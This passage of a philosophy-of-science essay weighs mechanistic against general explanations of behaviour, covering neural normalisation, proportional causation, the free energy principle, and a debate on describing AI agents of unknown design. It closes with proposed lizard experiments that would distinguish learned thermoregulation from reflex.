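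Neuroscientists have found normalisation in several sensory systems, including the fruit fly's sense of smell, and different circuits seem to carry it out. Describing one circuit wouldn't explain why so many perform the same computation. Chirimuuta argues that normalisation makes signalling more efficient. Neighbouring points in a scene tend to look alike, so neurons that each simply encoded their own part of the scene would send largely redundant signals. Simulations by Odelia Schwartz and Eero Simoncelli showed that normalisation makes the neurons' signals more independent.

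Efficiency explains what normalisation is good for, which a circuit diagram wouldn't. But showing that normalisation would be efficient supports this explanation only if the researcher defined efficiency before looking at the neurons. Otherwise the definition can be chosen to fit the neurons, just as the goalkeepers' early jump was called "optimal" because of how they would feel if they stood still.

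Mechanists have replied that efficiency explanations depend on mechanisms. Fuentes (2023), in *Efficient Mechanisms*, builds on an argument by Wajnerman Paz that we can't judge whether a strategy is optimal unless we know how the system carries it out. Fuentes concludes that one explanation can cover both how a system performs its function and why it does so in that way. *Pluralistic Mechanism* also argues that every explanation of this sort is at least partly mechanistic. That seems right for energy use, since we can't say that a code saves energy without knowing roughly how much energy a nerve impulse uses. But we can know that without knowing the wiring of each circuit, so Chirimuuta's point that many circuits can perform the same computation still holds.

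### The right grain

A third argument against always preferring the mechanism is that a less detailed description can be a better statement of the cause. In an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, a pigeon that pecks at anything red sees a scarlet triangle and pecks. The pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson triangle, so it is better to say that it pecked because the triangle was red than because it was scarlet. Yablo said that a cause stated at the right level of detail is *proportional* to its effect. "It pecks at anything red" also gives us more information about other cases than "it pecks at anything scarlet", because it covers every shade of red.

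Woodward (2018) develops this in *Explanatory autonomy* with the idea of conditional irrelevance. A detail is conditionally irrelevant if it makes no further difference once we have fixed the higher-level facts. Suppose a hundred cells in the lizard store the value of walking to the flat rock as their total firing rate. If the lizard makes the same choice whenever the total is 400 impulses per second, whichever cells produce them, we should explain the choice by the total. If silencing ten particular cells changes the choice even when the others fire more to keep the total the same, we need a finer description. *Autonomy generalised* adds that a higher-level description can make some lower-level details irrelevant but not others, so we may need to keep only a few.

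The same standard rules out descriptions that are too coarse. "It left the hot box because it minimises free energy" can't explain why the lizard left at noon rather than at eleven, because the FEP applied to it equally at both times. An active inference model may explain the timing. If at noon the expected free energy of staying rose above that of leaving, we could test whether that change made the lizard leave.

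But it is hard to say in general when a description has become too coarse. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, argues that on accounts like Woodward's, the preferred explanation can be so high-level that it is nearly vacuous. For example, "something happened that makes pigeons peck" covers red triangles, red squares and anything else that would have had the same effect. Woodward has since reformulated proportionality to avoid problems with earlier versions. He also favours explanations that describe stable relations, which continue to hold as background conditions change. In practice, we can ask whether a description identifies what to change. Someone who wants the pigeon to peck can act on "show it something red", but not on "do something that makes pigeons peck".

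We could also compare explanations by how many questions they let us answer about what would have happened if things had been different. Gebharter (2023) takes this approach in *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher-level causation and explanation*, but acknowledges that other measures may give different results. A mechanism lets us answer many such questions about one system, while a general principle lets us answer a few about many systems. Which one scores higher depends on how we count, so I doubt that a count alone can settle the choice between them.

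### Sketches and constraints

Several philosophers try to join the two kinds of description by making the general one part of the mechanistic one. The simplest way is to treat the general description as a sketch of a mechanism, with gaps that later research can fill. Craver accepts sketches but warns that filler terms such as "encode", "process" and "represent" can make a gap look like an explanation. "The lizard predicts that its temperature will stay constant" sketches a mechanism only if "predicts" stands for a brain state that we could look for and fail to find.

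Piekarski, in *Incorporating (variational) free energy models into mechanisms*, proposes a closer connection. Some mechanists think a mechanism includes constraints as well as moving parts. In an engine, the cylinder walls constrain the expanding gas so that it pushes the piston. Piekarski argues that variational free energy acts as a constraint on systems with generative models, and that predictive processing, the family of theories that includes predictive coding, describes the mechanisms under that constraint.

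Variational free energy is a measure of fit, not a physical quantity like the energy that pushes a piston. Friston has argued that the two coincide. Piekarski rejects that argument because it treats free energy as a tool for describing systems, whereas a constraint has to be real. He relies instead on research into neural computation and the thermodynamics of information.

The proposal works only if the constraint excludes something. A cylinder stops the gas from expanding sideways, and we can say what would happen without it. A defender should likewise be able to describe a brain mechanism that would be possible if variational free energy didn't constrain it. Paweł Gładziejewski, whose view Piekarski discusses, thinks the FEP constrains organisms so loosely that it may have no substantial implications for how they work, but he considers it a powerful guide for developing theories. This claim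 is much easier to defend, because a guide can be useful without being part of the mechanism it helps people find.

### Agents whose architecture nobody knows

Leventov's best argument for a general framework was about AI systems that didn't exist yet. Nobody knew, he wrote in 2023, whether the first AI with general human-level abilities would be an RL agent, some kind of transformer or a swarm of simpler systems, or how its design would change afterwards. People who want to plan for such a system need concepts that don't depend on its design. He thought "reward" was a poor choice because it applies to RL agents and not to language models. (Developers do use RL to train language models, so reward is part of how many of them came about. Whether it describes what they do after training is another question.)

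Byrnes's answer to Jeff Beck in the same discussion amounts to a reply. He wrote that if he understood a robot and its algorithm thoroughly enough, he could answer any question about what it would do, even without a definition of what it believed. He pointed out that the same problem arises with people. Someone may deny a claim aloud but act as if it were true, and a full account of their brain might still leave it unclear whether they believe it. Conversely, a perfect definition of "belief" wouldn't tell us how to build an intelligent machine or how the brain works.

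Byrnes is right about a robot he understands, but Leventov was asking about systems that nobody understands yet. Knowing the learning algorithm isn't enough, because engineers can know exactly how they trained a network and still not know what algorithm the trained network uses. Even someone with complete knowledge might have to work through the algorithm for as long as the robot would run to answer a question such as "will it ever leave the room?" Byrnes's argument therefore applies only when we know the algorithm and the environment and have a practical way to get an answer from them.

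Leventov's argument also has gaps. He has to show that some useful conclusion holds for every design he has in mind, and that it follows from the framework without extra assumptions about the agent. Some useful conclusions do hold across designs. For example, a controller with only two internal states can't remember which of three alarms rang, whatever its materials or programming, so we can rule it out for a job that requires this without inspecting its insides. But that follows from counting states and doesn't require the FEP. Leventov also named two other general frameworks, thermodynamic machine learning and the principle of maximal coding rate reduction, so a good case for having some general framework wouldn't by itself be a case for the FEP.

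He also argued that looking at components separately can mislead us. His example was a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces outputs such as images and another tries to tell them from real ones. We have to study how the two networks affect each other as well as what each does alone. But an account of that interaction is still an account of a mechanism, with the networks as its parts. The example supports describing the system at a higher level, which Byrnes could accept without adopting active inference.

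When a system's design is unknown, it makes sense to begin with general limits and behavioural tests, and to look for the mechanism as soon as the system's internals can be examined. Leventov's framework would be more persuasive if it produced a limit that people hadn't already found by other means.

### Seventh step: choose the description for the job

Once we know what we want from a description, we can usually say which kind to try first.

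| Purpose | Description to prefer | Evidence it needs | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict in familiar conditions | The shortest one that predicts well, even if it is only an as-if claim | It beats habit and chance on new trials of the same kind | It needs more and more exceptions |
| Predict in new conditions | A mechanism, at the coarsest grain that keeps what matters | Interventions, and correct predictions outside the original range | It works only after someone refits it to each new case |
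| Repair or alter the system | A mechanism detailed enough to include the part we would change | Changing that part has the predicted effect | The change does nothing, or has effects we can't account for |
| Compare unlike systems | A shared computation or general principle | A demonstration that their differences don't affect the behaviour we are comparing | It fits systems that don't behave that way |
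| Define a concept | A general principle or a normative model | It sorts clear cases correctly and says something definite about unclear ones | It includes rocks, or people keep changing it to save it |

A single project can need different explanations for different purposes. A zoologist who wants to know where lizards will be at noon tomorrow may need to know only that they seek about 35 degrees. The same zoologist might need a mechanism to predict how the lizards will behave in a summer hotter than any on record, and a general account of temperature control to compare them with bees.

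### Two experiments on the lizard

In the original dispute, one person describes the lizard as seeking a reward that is highest at a body temperature of 35 degrees. The other describes it as a controller with a set point of 35 degrees. If the warm and cool places in its enclosure never move, both people predict that it will go to the sun when cold and the shade when hot. They disagree only if the first means that the lizard learned where to go from past rewards and the second means that it follows a fixed reflex.

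The first experiment uses a fork with two arms, one with striped walls and one with plain walls, each leading to a shelter. One shelter is at 30 degrees and the other at 15, but the arms are equally warm, so the lizard can't feel the difference when it chooses. It starts each trial cold, and we swap the arms between left and right at random. During training, stripes lead to the warm shelter for half the lizards, and plain walls do for the other half. Then we reverse which pattern leads to the warm shelter.

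After the reversal, we should close one arm at a time so that the lizard visits both. A lizard trained with stripes leading to warmth might store *Q* values close to 30 for stripes and 15 for plain walls, and always choose the higher. If it could choose freely after the reversal, its value for stripes would fall towards 15 but never drop below it, so the lizard would never try the plain arm and find out that it is warm. It would look just like an animal with a fixed preference for stripes. With forced visits and a learning rate of 0.1, the stored values are about 23.0 for stripes and 22.0 for plain walls after six visits to each. After seven, they are 22.2 and 22.8, and the lizard should switch. Other lizards might learn more slowly, so we should allow many more visits before concluding that one can't switch.

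| Choices at the fork | What they would justify |
|---|---|
| Both groups choose at random throughout | A reflex such as "keep moving until warm" is enough for this task |
| Both groups choose the same pattern throughout | They have a fixed preference for that pattern |
| Each group comes to choose its own warm pattern, then switches after the reversal | They have a learned policy and can still revise it |
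| Each group comes to choose its own warm pattern but never switches | They learned a policy that has since become fixed, at least for this task |

The second experiment uses the 1967 method of warming the brain stem directly. This time both shelters are at 20 degrees, and a device warms a cold lizard's brain stem when it enters one shelter but not the other. We vary which shelter triggers the warming from one lizard to the next and ensure that each animal visits both equally often.

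Spending longer in the shelter where the device warms its brain stem isn't evidence that a lizard has learned, because a lizard that simply keeps moving while its brain stem is cold would do the same. Instead, we switch the device off the next day and record only which shelter each lizard enters first. A lizard with only a fixed reflex to present temperature would not prefer either. If we test 20 lizards once each and they choose at random, there is only about a 2 per cent chance that 15 or more will first enter the shelter where they had been warmed.

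If the lizards prefer that shelter, they have learned from a change in brain temperature, which is evidence about what serves as the reward. If they learned in the first experiment but choose at random in this one, the reward may depend on the temperature of the skin or the rest of the body. If they choose at random in both, we have no evidence that they learn where warmth is, and a zoologist would need other grounds for calling them reinforcement learners.

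Learning in both experiments would justify saying that something inside the lizard retains the results of its past choices and affects its next choice. But this learning wouldn't show that the lizard runs the simple *Q* rule or PPO. An active inference agent that updated its beliefs about the shelters could also pass both tests.

The difference between learning and reflex matters more to a lizard keeper than any of these labels. A lizard that wanders by reflex until it is warm will find a heat lamp wherever the keeper moves it. A lizard that relies only on what it has learned may keep returning to the old corner, and if it always goes to the place it values most, it may not find the lamp unless the keeper carries it there.
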